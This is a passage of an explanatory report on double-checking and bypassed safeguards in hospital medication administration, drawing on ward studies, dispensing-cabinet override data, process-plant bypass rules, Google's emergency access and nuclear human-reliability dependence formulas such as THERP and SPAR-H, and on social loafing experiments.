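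Westbrook's side replies that when hospitals order independent checks, they get primed ones. The Sydney hospital told nurses, in a detailed policy with a flow chart, not to share information before or during the check. Nurses nearly always found a colleague, as the policy required, but then did the check together. More training might not change this, because the obstacles are largely practical. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. Nurses in the 2026 simulation trial by Westbrook's group overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards.

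Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, obtained the policies of 94 acute hospital trusts, which run public hospitals in England, and found that most neither emphasised nor explained that the two people should check independently. Every policy required double checks for controlled drugs such as opioids, but the trusts differed widely on which other medicines needed them, including insulin for adults. The trusts' medication safety officers said that staff commonly departed from the policy, though only 48 officers answered the survey.

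Both sides are partly right because they address different questions. ISMP considers whether a well-performed independent check can catch errors, and the ward studies do not show that it can't. But a hospital deciding whether to require a second check after an override must consider what its nurses will do in practice. It should expect a primed check rather than an independent one unless it gives nurses time, clear instructions and a colleague who is free.

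ISMP's best remaining argument is that hospitals demand too many checks. In Sydney, nurses needed a colleague to check 69% of doses, and a nurse might check more carefully if asked only occasionally. The Michigan hospital is a partial test of this, because it had already shortened its list of drugs that need a second check and still saw no improvement, but its nurses also used a bar-code scanner.

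### When the other safeguards are off

Westbrook lists electronic medication records, bar-code scanning and automatic dispensing among the changes that have made medication safer since double-checking began. This is a good reason to rely less on a second nurse while the technology works, but not to do without one when someone has overridden the scanner or the dispensing cabinet.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) suggests that technology helps explain the Michigan result. Computers probably did the dose calculations, and scanning was often equivalent to a double check. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer stops ten times as many errors with the safeguard off as with it on, and a study based on incident reports could easily miss the smaller number. A second nurse could therefore appear to add nothing in Michigan and still be valuable during an override.

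The same explanation does not work for Sydney. There were about 72 errors per 100 doses, so the second nurse had plenty to find, yet the mandatory check made little measurable difference. Some of these errors may have been local habits that both nurses regarded as normal. If so, the result is less relevant to random slips, such as picking up the wrong vial. But it still gives reason to doubt that a colleague will find more errors just because there are more to find.

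Patient Safety Solutions would keep second checks in hospitals without bar-code scanning, and for programming pumps that deliver some chemotherapy drugs. It also warns against trusting the scanner too much. In one example, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the scan confirmed that the nurse had the right patient, drug and dose. The nurse realised that the dose was too high only after giving the injection.

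Researchers in England are preparing a better test of single-checking. In *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to remove many routine double checks from six wards or clinical services in three trusts. Nurses will normally check alone, and the electronic prescribing system will no longer require a second signature for the medicines concerned. New and temporary staff will be able to discuss a specific point, such as a difficult calculation, with a colleague without a full double check. Observers will watch 360 to 1,080 doses in total, before and after the change, and compare them with patients' records.

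This first study will test whether the change is practical. It has no randomised comparison group, and the researchers do not plan to test whether any difference in errors is statistically significant. They intend to use it to design a randomised trial with a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in errors they would accept before concluding that single-checking is worse. The first study excludes cancer wards and the Michigan pilot excluded chemotherapy, so neither covers one of the uses for which second checks have the most support. The wards will keep using their electronic prescribing systems, so the results will apply to single-checking with those systems in use.

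## The case for limiting the bypass instead

ISMP and Westbrook disagree about second-nurse checks, but both trust bar-code scanners and similar technology more than a person's vigilance. The third view builds on that point: if a colleague is a weak substitute for the safeguard, a hospital or plant should concentrate on keeping the safeguard on. Staff should bypass it only when they must, as briefly as possible, and without losing other protection.

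Most of the evidence for this view consists of counts of bypasses and the reasons people give for them. Little of it measures second checks or how people perform once automation has failed.

### Why a barrier ranks above a person

Safety engineers often rank protective measures by how much each depends on somebody paying attention. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by physical barriers, hard stops (points where a device or program will not continue), warnings, and finally human vigilance. The examples in the table come from a best-practice guide by ISMP (2024).

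| Control | Example | What a person must still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Stop stocking injectable promethazine, an anti-nausea drug that can destroy tissue | Nothing |
| Physical barrier | Supply vincristine in a small infusion bag, not a syringe | Very little, because the bag holds too much fluid to inject into the spine |
| Hard stop | Block daily methotrexate orders until somebody verifies that the patient has cancer | Whether the diagnosis is right |
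| Warning | Label paralysing drugs "patient must be ventilated" | The label, and whether this patient is on a ventilator |
| Human check | Double-check the printed methotrexate instructions before the patient goes home | The word "daily" where it should say "weekly" |

Vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, belongs in a vein and is usually fatal in the spinal fluid. ISMP knows of more than 130 cases worldwide in which somebody gave it by the wrong route, often after mistaking the syringe for one holding a drug meant for the spine, but of none in which staff injected it into the spine from an infusion bag. Reports like these don't establish an error rate, but the difference is unlikely to be luck, because the bag protects the patient even when everyone in the room is confused about the drug.

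In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers alarms that an operator must answer to prevent an accident. For the basic type, HSE accepts that the alarm and the operator together reduce risk by a factor of up to 10, which means stopping at most 90% of accidents. If they replace an automatic shutdown that reduces risk a hundredfold, the plant becomes at least ten times as dangerous. HSE allows a larger factor for some alarms but classes those as full safety systems. These are rough planning figures for a person answering an alarm, not measured detection rates for a second checker.

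### How often staff bypass safeguards, and why

The one-in-ten figure for scanner overrides that Grissinger cites comes from Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They watched nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five, and analysed a month of override records from four. Nurses gave 31,772 of 307,698 doses, or 10.3%, without a confirming scan. For 24,620 of these, the recorded reason was that the bar code would not scan. Fewer than 300 overrides fell into the categories that included emergencies.

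Most of these overrides therefore came from problems with labels and equipment, which a hospital can fix without asking anyone to be more careful. Some bar codes could not be scanned because they were covered by a sticker reminding nurses to scan them. But the recorded reasons may be unreliable. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation affiliated with ISMP, received 93 responses to the survey described in *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026). Respondents said that nurses often pick the first reason on the list, such as a broken scanner.

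Some bypasses also never appear in override records. Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' bar codes on doorjambs, clipboards and nurses' belt rings. A nurse who scans one of these gets a normal confirmation without going near the patient's wristband. The bypass is unannounced, because a colleague who reads the record sees a successful scan. The practice has not disappeared, since only 53% of respondents to the ECRI survey said their hospital had fully adopted measures against substitute bar codes.

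When a hospital relies on its scanning system to prompt the second check, a single override can remove both protections. Some hospitals set up the system to require a second nurse's confirmation for high-risk drugs, but nurses avoided this by overriding the drug in the system, or the second nurse confirmed it without looking.

Override rates for drug cabinets vary. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, by Said, Joosub and colleagues, notes that there is no national standard for an acceptable rate. Drug Topics' *Toolkit to evaluates automated dispensing station overrides* describes a health system that aimed to keep its rate below 1%. In one hospital unit in June 2025, staff used an override for 401 of 6,845 removals, or 5.9%, according to the conference poster *Analyzing override patterns in automated dispensing systems in a clinical unit*. Apparently only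 63 of the 401 were justified, and in 199 cases nobody ever prescribed the drug.

The 199 cases without an order are a serious problem for the second check. Without an order to compare the vial with, a colleague can only ask the nurse what the doctor wanted, so her check is primed at best. Some of these cases may have been spoken requests that nobody entered afterwards, but the colleague would still have had no written order to check against.

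Staff often override dispensing cabinets for reasons other than need. A study of a children's emergency department, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, found that many overrides were not urgent and could have been avoided. The studies reviewed in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* suggest other causes, including queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits.

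However, a low override rate is not always a good sign. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies of the warnings doctors see when prescribing. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the warnings, and reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Where nearly all the overrides are appropriate, the hospital should remove the useless warnings rather than stop doctors from dismissing them.

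### Tighter rules at the drug cabinet

ISMP would start by limiting overrides to a short list of drugs, mainly antidotes, life-sustaining drugs, and drugs for acute pain or severe vomiting. Even for a listed drug, the nurse must have an order, which can be spoken, and an urgent reason not to wait for the pharmacist. ISMP still included cabinet overrides among its priorities in the 2026 edition of its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*.

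The cabinet can also require a reason before it opens. For paralysing drugs, ISMP wants nurses to enter the purpose and confirm that the patient is or will be on a ventilator, with no option to select "other". A nurse who has picked the wrong drug is then asked a question that doesn't fit her patient. This can expose the mistake without a second person, though a hurried nurse may still confirm without reading.

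Requiring nurses to type more letters of a drug's name makes them less likely to pick the wrong drug. One intensive care unit reported three mix-ups between diazepam and diltiazem at its cabinet, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory. Typing "di" can bring up both drugs, but "diaze" leaves only diazepam. ISMP has recommended at least five letters since 2019, and the drug-cabinet death of 2017 made the advice more urgent. Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets* reports that the cabinet makers Omnicell and BD Pyxis both now offer the feature, but hospitals have to turn it on. Five letters do not separate every pair, since the opioids hydrocodone and hydromorphone both begin with "hydro".

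A hospital can also keep the bedside scanner in use after a cabinet override, as an expert recommends in Relias Media's *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk*. The override skips the pharmacist's review, but the scanner can still check the drug and the patient against the order. It would catch a wrong vial, though not a wrong order. The scanner needs an order in the computer, so if the doctor has only given the order verbally, the nurse may have to override the scanner too. If there is time, somebody should enter the order before the nurse gives the drug.

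Pharmacists and nurse managers should then review the overrides to find people who use them often or take more than one dose at a time. This review depends on accurate records. VA OIG's *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025) examined a related shortcut at US veterans' hospitals, where staff remove drugs under generic information instead of a patient's name. The inspectors estimated that hospitals could not fully account for 46% of 23,500 such removals of high-risk drugs in one year.

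### Time limits and substitute protection in process plants

Refineries and chemical works have automated systems that shut down equipment when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Staff have to bypass parts of these systems to test or repair them. The international standard IEC 61511 sets conditions for doing so, and HSE's *Discipline guidance* recognises it as relevant good practice, which inspectors use to assess whether a plant complies with the law.

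*Triconex Safety View*, a document from the safety-system maker Schneider Electric, reproduces the main conditions for keeping a plant running with a safety device in bypass. A hazard analysis must have determined that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must have procedures to follow before and during the bypass and before they end it, and they must know the maximum time it may last.

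Suppose a plant needs to replace the sensor that stops a pump before a tank overflows. Engineers first work out how much risk the sensor removes. They might then station an operator at a separate level gauge, within reach of the pump's stop button, and allow the sensor to be bypassed for up to four hours. If the repair takes longer, the crew must stop the pump or apply again. If an overflow is equally likely at any time, a four-hour bypass carries a sixth of the risk of a full-day one.

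Under this rule, a second signature on the permit would not be enough, because it does nothing to stop an overflow. The operator at the gauge also replaces a machine, but she has her own source of information, one thing to watch and the means to act. A hospital could similarly ask which part of the pharmacist's review a colleague will replace during an override, and whether the colleague has the patient's weight and allergies in front of her. IEC 61511 describes good practice, though, and does not prove that plants which follow it have fewer accidents.

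### Emergency access with a second authoriser

*How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes comparable limits for engineers working on the computers that run Google's services. Engineers normally use safe proxies, programs that accept only certain commands. An engineer who needs wider access must give a reason and get approval from another authorised person, which Google calls multi-party authorisation. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency.

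Emergency access typically expires in less than a day, and Google monitors what the engineer does with it. For the most critical services, a security team audits every case afterwards, partly to improve the normal tools so that engineers need emergency access less often. Google also expects some engineers to resist the proxies, so it gives them a "breakglass" route around them for emergencies.

The approver mainly decides whether the bypass should happen. In a hospital, the colleague usually arrives after the nurse has pressed override, when there is already pressure to give the drug. Google designed its rule mainly to prevent misuse and limit the damage from stolen accounts. An approver who agrees that the emergency is real may still have no chance to notice an honest mistake in the repair. For risky commands, Google requires approval of the command itself, which is closer to a second check.

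### Do limits reduce errors?

There is little evidence that limiting bypasses reduces errors. AHRQ PSNet's *Assessing and monitoring override medications in automated dispensing devices* (2017) summarises a 2006 study in which an expert panel revised a hospital's override list and the researchers measured the change in opioid overrides. A fall in overrides would be encouraging, but errors might not fall with it, because staff may find another way around the safeguard. The Pennsylvania advisory describes staff using a cabinet's inventory function, which exists for counting stock, to take drugs without a pharmacist's review.

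Koppel and colleagues give indirect evidence of the errors a bypass can let through. Over one year at the four hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 scanner alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans of a drug or patient. At that rate, the 31,772 doses that nurses gave without a confirming scan in one month would include roughly 120 mismatches. This estimate is crude, because a mismatch may be harmless and the overridden doses may have differed from the rest, but it does suggest that a hospital with working bar codes would prevent some errors.

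### When a bypass is unavoidable

Some bypasses will happen under any rules. ISMP has received reports of patients who died or were seriously harmed because they waited too long for an antidote or rescue drug, such as adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Equipment also fails. In Koppel's month of records, nurses gave 575 doses without a scan because of flat batteries, computer downtime and similar faults. A colleague may then be the only defence left. Google makes an exception that lets one person act alone if its engineers are locked out of their own systems, and it keeps a complete record of the session.

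Supporters of limits, including ISMP and Grissinger, generally accept this and still want a colleague's check for high-alert drugs. Limits also make that check more practical. At the Sydney average of 6.4 minutes per check, a colleague would need about 43 hours to check all 401 overrides on the poster, but less than seven hours to check the 63 that were apparently justified.

The earlier worked example can show how the two approaches combine. It had 20 errors in 1,000 actions and a safeguard that stopped 90% of the errors. Suppose staff bypass the safeguard for some actions, these actions contain errors at the usual rate, and a colleague checks only these actions.

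| Share of actions bypassed | Errors that get through, no colleague | Errors that get through, colleague catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a 10% bypass rate, adding a second-person check helps slightly more than cutting bypasses to 3%. But if the second person catches only 33% of errors, the rate at which pairs in Douglass's trial caught the wrong dose, 3.1 errors get through and cutting bypasses is clearly better. The bypasses that remain after a cut will be the urgent ones, which may contain more errors than the average action and leave less time to find them.

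Neither an override list nor a permit helps with a silent failure, which still calls for routine tests and checks like those the NRC requires after maintenance.

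## Are two people's errors independent?

Suppose a nurse gets 10% of some difficult doses wrong, and a colleague who checks them misses 5% of errors, as ISMP's figure of 95% detection implies. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.5% of doses will still be wrong after the check. This is correct only if the 5% holds for the errors this nurse makes, under the conditions in which she makes them.

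The chance that both people fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The NRC uses this general rule in its step-by-step guidance to SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error at nuclear plants. An analyst can replace P(B | A) with the second person's ordinary failure rate only if the first person's failure doesn't change the chance of the second's.

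Two people's errors can be linked even if neither influences the other. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, treat the first failure as evidence about whatever the two tasks share, such as a procedure or an instrument. In the earlier example of the confusing drug label, a nurse's chance of misreading a random vial is 0.5%. If her colleague has already misread it, the chance rises to 50%, because the label must be one of the confusing ones. The paper separately models cases in which the first failure makes the next task harder, for example by using up time, but it does not measure either effect.

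A measured detection rate may already include some dependence between the two people's errors. If Campbell's 95% comes from mistakes that pharmacy staff made in normal work, the 5% that checkers missed reflects whatever the two people had in common. Grasha's researchers planted the errors, so the checker had much less in common with the source of the error, and the detection rate should be closer to an independent one. Neither rate applies to a bypass that gives the two people more in common than they had in the pharmacy.

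### The THERP formulas

The standard correction for dependence comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, described in Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), by A. D. Swain and H. E. Guttmann. The analyst judges how closely two tasks are connected, for instance in function, place and time, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails given that the first has failed. In the table, N is the second person's failure rate without dependence.

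| Level of dependence | Second person's failure rate once the first has failed | If N is 5% | Doses still wrong, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 9.75% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 52.5% | 5.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one, *a* + (1 − *a*)N. The degree of dependence, *a*, is 0 at the zero level and 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100% at the next four. One way to read the formula is that in a fraction *a* of cases the second person is certain to fail too, and in the rest she fails at her usual rate, N.

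High dependence limits how much a hospital can gain from a better checker. Cutting the colleague's own miss rate from 5% to 1% would then reduce wrong doses only from 5.25% to 5.05%. If the two people's errors were independent, the same improvement would reduce them from 0.5% to 0.1%. When dependence is high, the hospital would do better to give the colleague a separate source of information than to train her to look harder at the same one.

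Even modest dependence between two people's errors matters for overrides. In the earlier example, a colleague called in only when the safeguard was off had to catch 90% of errors to match the safeguard. A colleague who would catch 95% if the two people's errors were independent still catches just over 90% at low dependence, but only 81% at moderate dependence.

### How reliable are the formulas?

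According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for its degrees of dependence and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Choosing a level also takes judgement, and methods differ on what the analyst should consider. *Dependency Analysis of Human Failures in Multi-unit Scenarios* (Park, Arigi and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods used for nuclear plants. Five include whether the two tasks happen in the same place, but only four include stress, and only one includes whether there are enough staff. Two analysts could therefore assign different levels to the same override without either making a mistake.

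Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that the formulas can even give impossible answers. Suppose two nurses calculate the same dose separately, and one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. They cannot both be wrong more than 5% of the time, yet the formulas give 5.3% at high dependence and 10% at complete dependence. This is less of a problem when the second nurse inspects finished work, because her 5% is then the share of the first nurse's errors that she misses, not a share of all doses.

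Herberger and Boring also object that THERP has no formula for negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who fails to start one pump may be more likely to start the next one correctly. In Douglass's trial, which tested second checks but not failed automation, pairs noticed more errors than would be expected if each nurse missed errors independently, perhaps because one nurse helped the other.

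*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) describes a newer NRC method that ties the correction to a stated cause. The analyst first asks whether two tasks share equipment, time, people, place or procedure. A quick screening then adds to the second task's failure rate: 5% if the first failure gives people a biased idea of what is happening or puts them in an unfamiliar situation, 10% if it does both, and 30% if it gives them a plainly wrong idea.

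The method combines these additions with the ordinary failure rate as THERP does. In the dosing example, the colleague's miss rate would rise from 5% to 9.75%, 14.5% or 33.5%, and between 1.0% and 3.4% of doses would still be wrong. The NRC designed the method for successive actions during a reactor accident, so applying it to a nurse's check is an extrapolation.

The method assumes complete dependence only when both tasks use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to recover in between. Two nurses working from the same misprinted dosing chart, with no other reference available, would meet all three conditions.

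### Refitting the formulas to data

Yang and Park have begun to replace the assumed degrees of dependence with measured ones. They used records from an Idaho National Laboratory programme in which 36 students and 36 professional operators ran simplified reactor simulators. The analysis covers only the students, because the professionals rarely made errors, and only one scenario, raising a reactor's power from 2% to 50% in automatic mode.

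For each pair of steps, Yang and Park calculated what share of the students who failed the earlier step also failed the later one. If that share is *c*, the degree of dependence is (*c* − N) / (1 − N). For example, if *c* is 50% and N is close to zero, the degree of dependence is about 50%, which is THERP's high level.

The paper lists results for eight pairs of steps, with degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14.3%. The data are too thin to conclude from these results that analysts who assume low or moderate dependence are too optimistic. Each pair has only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and one of the two 100% results comes from a single student. The list also includes no pairs without a joint failure, which would have scored zero.

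The result also depends on N, which Yang and Park could not measure. They used the standard value of 0.1% from SPAR-H, although students failed the earlier steps in 6% to 33% of trials. If N for step 8.4, which students failed about a third of the time, were one third, the step's dependence on step 4.1 would fall from 53% to 30%. Yang and Park avoided the observed rates because earlier mistakes may already have raised them, so the true value of N could lie between 0.1% and the observed rate.

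Yang and Park then tested six possible causes of dependence. Dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the display, with the other factors held constant. It was 28 points higher when the steps needed different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on it are parts of one task. Using a different page of the paper procedure made no significant difference. The six factors together explained 36.5% of the variation, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

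The experiment followed one person through successive steps and did not test second checks or failed automation. A student who misunderstands the plant takes that misunderstanding into the next step, but a colleague may not share it, so these figures could be too high for two people. The finding about the display is the most relevant to second checks, because a confusing screen that misleads one person twice could also mislead two people.

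### Crediting more than one checker

SPAR-H uses THERP's five levels of dependence and adds a rule for repeated checks. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains how to apply it. The analyst chooses the level for the first checker, then should assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker of the same work and at least high dependence for any later ones.

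In the dosing example, an independent first checker leaves 0.5% of doses wrong. Under the SPAR-H rule, a second checker with the same 5% miss rate reduces the share of wrong doses to 0.09%, and a third reduces it only to 0.05%. If all three were independent, about 0.001% would remain wrong. This supports ISMP's advice against having another nurse repeat a calculation that several people have already confirmed.

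Whaley and Kelly say that analysts often apply the rule where it does not belong. The rule is meant for a checker who stands at the operator's shoulder, when the relationship between the two matters. Whaley and Kelly expect dependence if, for example, the two know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form. The minimum levels of dependence are meant to make the analyst ask how rigorous the check is, and an analyst can choose a lower level by recording a compelling reason. Whaley and Kelly cite no measurements of checkers to support the minimum levels.

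Their description is close to what observers saw in Sydney, where nearly all the mandatory checks were primed. To claim low dependence, a hospital would need to show that its nurses work differently.

### What breaks dependence

Whaley and Kelly trace dependence between major actions to a misunderstanding of the situation that lasts from one action to the next. If an operator understands the situation but presses the wrong button, Whaley and Kelly see no reason to expect another failure. If the operator has misdiagnosed the problem, later actions are likely to be wrong too, until something changes the diagnosis, such as an alarm, a colleague with a fresh view, or evidence that the current approach is not working.

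A different crew or a long delay may not be enough, because people in the same organisation can share the same assumptions. New information also has no effect if people explain it away. Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe pilots who had to verify a panel during two successive checklists. They looked at it both times but failed to notice that it showed an incorrect system setting.

Whaley and Kelly illustrate their approach with a real event at a reactor shut down for maintenance. A relief valve opened and stayed open, and about 2,000 gallons of cooling water drained from the reactor's cooling system. The operators recognised the problem and stopped the loss within 17 minutes. To estimate how likely the event had been to damage the reactor core, the NRC then had to consider what would have happened if the operators had not believed the readings that showed the water level falling.

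In that case vapour bubbles would have formed in the pumps (cavitation), and alarms would have sounded. Whaley and Kelly argue that this would have forced the operators to think again, so they assign zero dependence between the missed diagnosis and the later response. That is a strong assumption, since operators who disbelieve one instrument might also disbelieve an alarm.

Bypassing an automated safeguard often removes the new information that would correct a mistaken belief. If a nurse has picked up the wrong vial and is sure it is the right one, scanning it can reveal the mistake. Once she overrides the scanner, her colleague has to catch the mistake, and can do so only by consulting something other than the nurse's account.

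Whaley and Kelly's guidance draws on general research into memory and decision-making. They describe much of it as new and say that nobody has evaluated it for use in current risk models, so their account of what breaks dependence is an informed inference.

### Floors under joint error rates

Multiplying several small error rates can give an implausibly low result. If a worker makes an error 1% of the time and three independent checkers each miss 5% of errors, the predicted rate is one uncorrected error in 800,000 actions. Over that many actions, something is likely to affect all four people at once.

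The guidance document NUREG-1792 suggested that analysts should not normally let the combined probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence fall below about 1 in 100,000, because they can rarely rule out unusual shared causes, even a heart attack. Later guidance sometimes lowered this floor to 1 in a million.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) sets out the arguments for and against setting a minimum value for the joint probability of human errors. A minimum keeps an important accident sequence visible when an analyst has wrongly assumed that the errors are independent. It also allows for causes that the methods leave out, such as a poor safety culture.

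But the same floor can make an accident with two or three chances of recovery look as likely as one with four or five. It can also count the same cause twice. If one crew member's heart attack would make the response fail in two sequences, the model adds the floor for each, as if there were two heart attacks. The plant also can't use a floor to work out what to improve.

Presley and colleagues suggest that the original guidance may have intended the number as a prompt to look again for dependence, although many analysts treated it as an absolute lower limit. Using it as a prompt seems better, because nobody has measured where the limit is. The limit makes no difference when a single colleague checks an override, because even the 0.5% in the dosing example is 500 times higher, and that figure could still be far too optimistic.

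### What the two people share during a bypass

A bypass can give two people a shared reason to fail that they would not have in routine work. The evidence for the possible causes is uneven, and none of it measures how dependent the two people's errors are when a second check is done during a bypass.

| Shared cause | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The same misleading display | Yang and Park found more dependence between steps that used the same area of a display | Measured for one person's successive steps, inferred for two people |
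| The same time pressure | Presley and colleagues list it among contributors to shared failures | Inferred for second checks |
| The same belief that the bypass is justified | In 13 of Grissinger's 70 order-entry reports, a doctor and then a pharmacist overrode the same type of alert | Shared failures counted, but the shared belief inferred |
| The same gap in training | The NRC names guidance on bypassing safety functions as an area where training may be deficient | Inferred |

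A misleading display is the best supported of these. Presley and colleagues include serious instrument errors among the hidden faults that could keep a crew on the wrong course throughout an accident. If a safeguard normally compares two instruments and someone bypasses it because their readings differ, a second operator who reads the same faulty instrument adds almost no protection.

Time pressure works differently, because it can make both people more error-prone without linking their errors in any other way. In an invented example, half of all doses are given calmly and half in a hurry. The nurse gets 2% of doses wrong when calm and 18% when hurried, and her colleague misses 1% of her errors when calm and 9% when hurried. Their averages are still 10% and 5%, but after the check 0.8% of all doses and 1.6% of hurried doses remain wrong. If the hospital allows overrides only in emergencies,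 the 1.6% figure is the relevant one.

SPAR-H raises each person's failure rate to allow for stress and lack of time. Whaley and Kelly warn against also correcting for dependence unless something else links the two failures, because the correction would count the same pressure twice. A hospital could adjust its rates in the same way if it knew how many errors a hurried colleague misses after an override, but ISMP's table does not include that figure. The pressure may also matter less than expected, since Grasha found that workload did not affect error detection in a pharmacy.

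Two people may plausibly share a belief that the bypass is justified, but this is harder to demonstrate. A nurse who asks for a check may explain that the patient is in pain, the pharmacist is busy and the order is routine. Even if all of this is true, hearing it may lead the colleague to accept the order along with the reason for hurrying. Grissinger's 13 reports do not show why the pharmacist also overrode the alert, or how often a pharmacist stopped an order after the doctor had dismissed the alert. If the alerts were usually false, for example, each person could have learned separately to ignore them.

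If the belief spreads from one person to the other, a hospital could change how staff announce a bypass. The nurse could tell her colleague that no pharmacist has reviewed the order, then wait to explain why she overrode the safeguard until the colleague has checked the drug and dose.

People may also put less effort into a check they share, which would be a further source of dependence.

### Measuring dependence during a bypass

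To estimate dependence, researchers need both people's answers to the same cases, recorded before they confer. In a simulator, they could turn off a dose alert, tell both nurses it is off, and ask each to calculate the dose and identify the drug separately. They could then compare the share of cases both nurses got wrong with the product of their separate error rates, which is the share expected if their errors were independent. Running the same cases with the alert on would show whether turning it off had changed the result.

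The researchers would also need to vary what the nurses share. Some pairs could read the same display and others separate ones. Some checkers could have two minutes and others unlimited time, and only some would hear why the first nurse had overridden the alert. The researchers should compare observed and predicted joint errors separately for each set of conditions, or differences in difficulty could look like one nurse influencing the other.

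A separate study could test checks of finished work, using the rates in the dosing example. Over 1,000 doses, an independent colleague would miss about 5 errors, compared with about 10 at low dependence and 53 at high dependence. A study of that size could easily distinguish high dependence from none, but detecting low dependence reliably would take at least twice as many doses. The study would also need to measure the colleague's miss rate on errors that researchers had planted under neutral conditions, to provide an independent rate for comparison.

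Hospitals could collect some of the data during real overrides. When time allows, the colleague could enter her own dose before the computer shows her the nurse's, and a pharmacist could later work out the correct dose without seeing either answer. The records would show how often both people were wrong, but they would leave out the most urgent cases.

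## Do people check less when they share the check?

People sometimes put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when they did it in a group. A nurse who knows a colleague will also check a dose may look less carefully at the label, and the colleague may do the same.

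Loafing makes each person miss more errors, whether or not the other person misses the same ones. It is a separate problem from dependence, which makes two people miss the same errors. If a hospital measured how well nurses check alone and used that to calculate how many errors two should catch together, it could overestimate the number for both reasons.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, lists conditions that make loafing more likely. People do less when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work only duplicates someone else's. A second check always involves duplication, a shared signature can hide who contributed what, and a trusted colleague can be seen as good at the task.

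Sharing a check can also make people work harder. People tend to do simple, well-practised tasks better in front of an audience, and some try harder to compensate for a weak partner. In Douglass's trial, pairs of nurses noticed more planted errors than expected from two nurses working independently, so people who share a check don't always loaf.

### Two people watching one automated process

Two aviation experiments had found pairs no better than individuals at catching autopilot failures, but the researchers did not record how much each person checked. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded every check. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, each ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed the coolant and monitored an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers.

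For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it planned to take. A participant could check the diagnosis by opening the two readings it depended on. If she did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. There were 144 trials.

The researchers told one group that they were working alone. They told the other group that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers, that both were responsible, and that only their combined performance would count. A partition separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk.

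| Who checked | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 84.6 | 59% |
| At least one of the two partners | 125.0 | 87% |
| Calculated: two independent people, each checking as often as someone working alone | 137.0 | 95% |

People who believed they had a partner made about a quarter fewer checks. Together, two partners covered about 13 more trials than one person did, roughly half the gain expected if each had worked as hard as someone alone. The partners made 169 checks to cover 125 trials, and their checks overlapped slightly less than chance would predict, so the loss came from reduced effort, not from a tendency to skip the same trials.

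The difference between the pairs and the people working alone was not statistically significant, but with only nine pairs, drawn from half of the 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of this size. The trend over time is more worrying, because people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first two of 12 blocks. The two groups did not differ in how motivated they said they were.

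Because the automation never failed in this experiment, the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two further experiments that included failures. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners combined did no better than one person.

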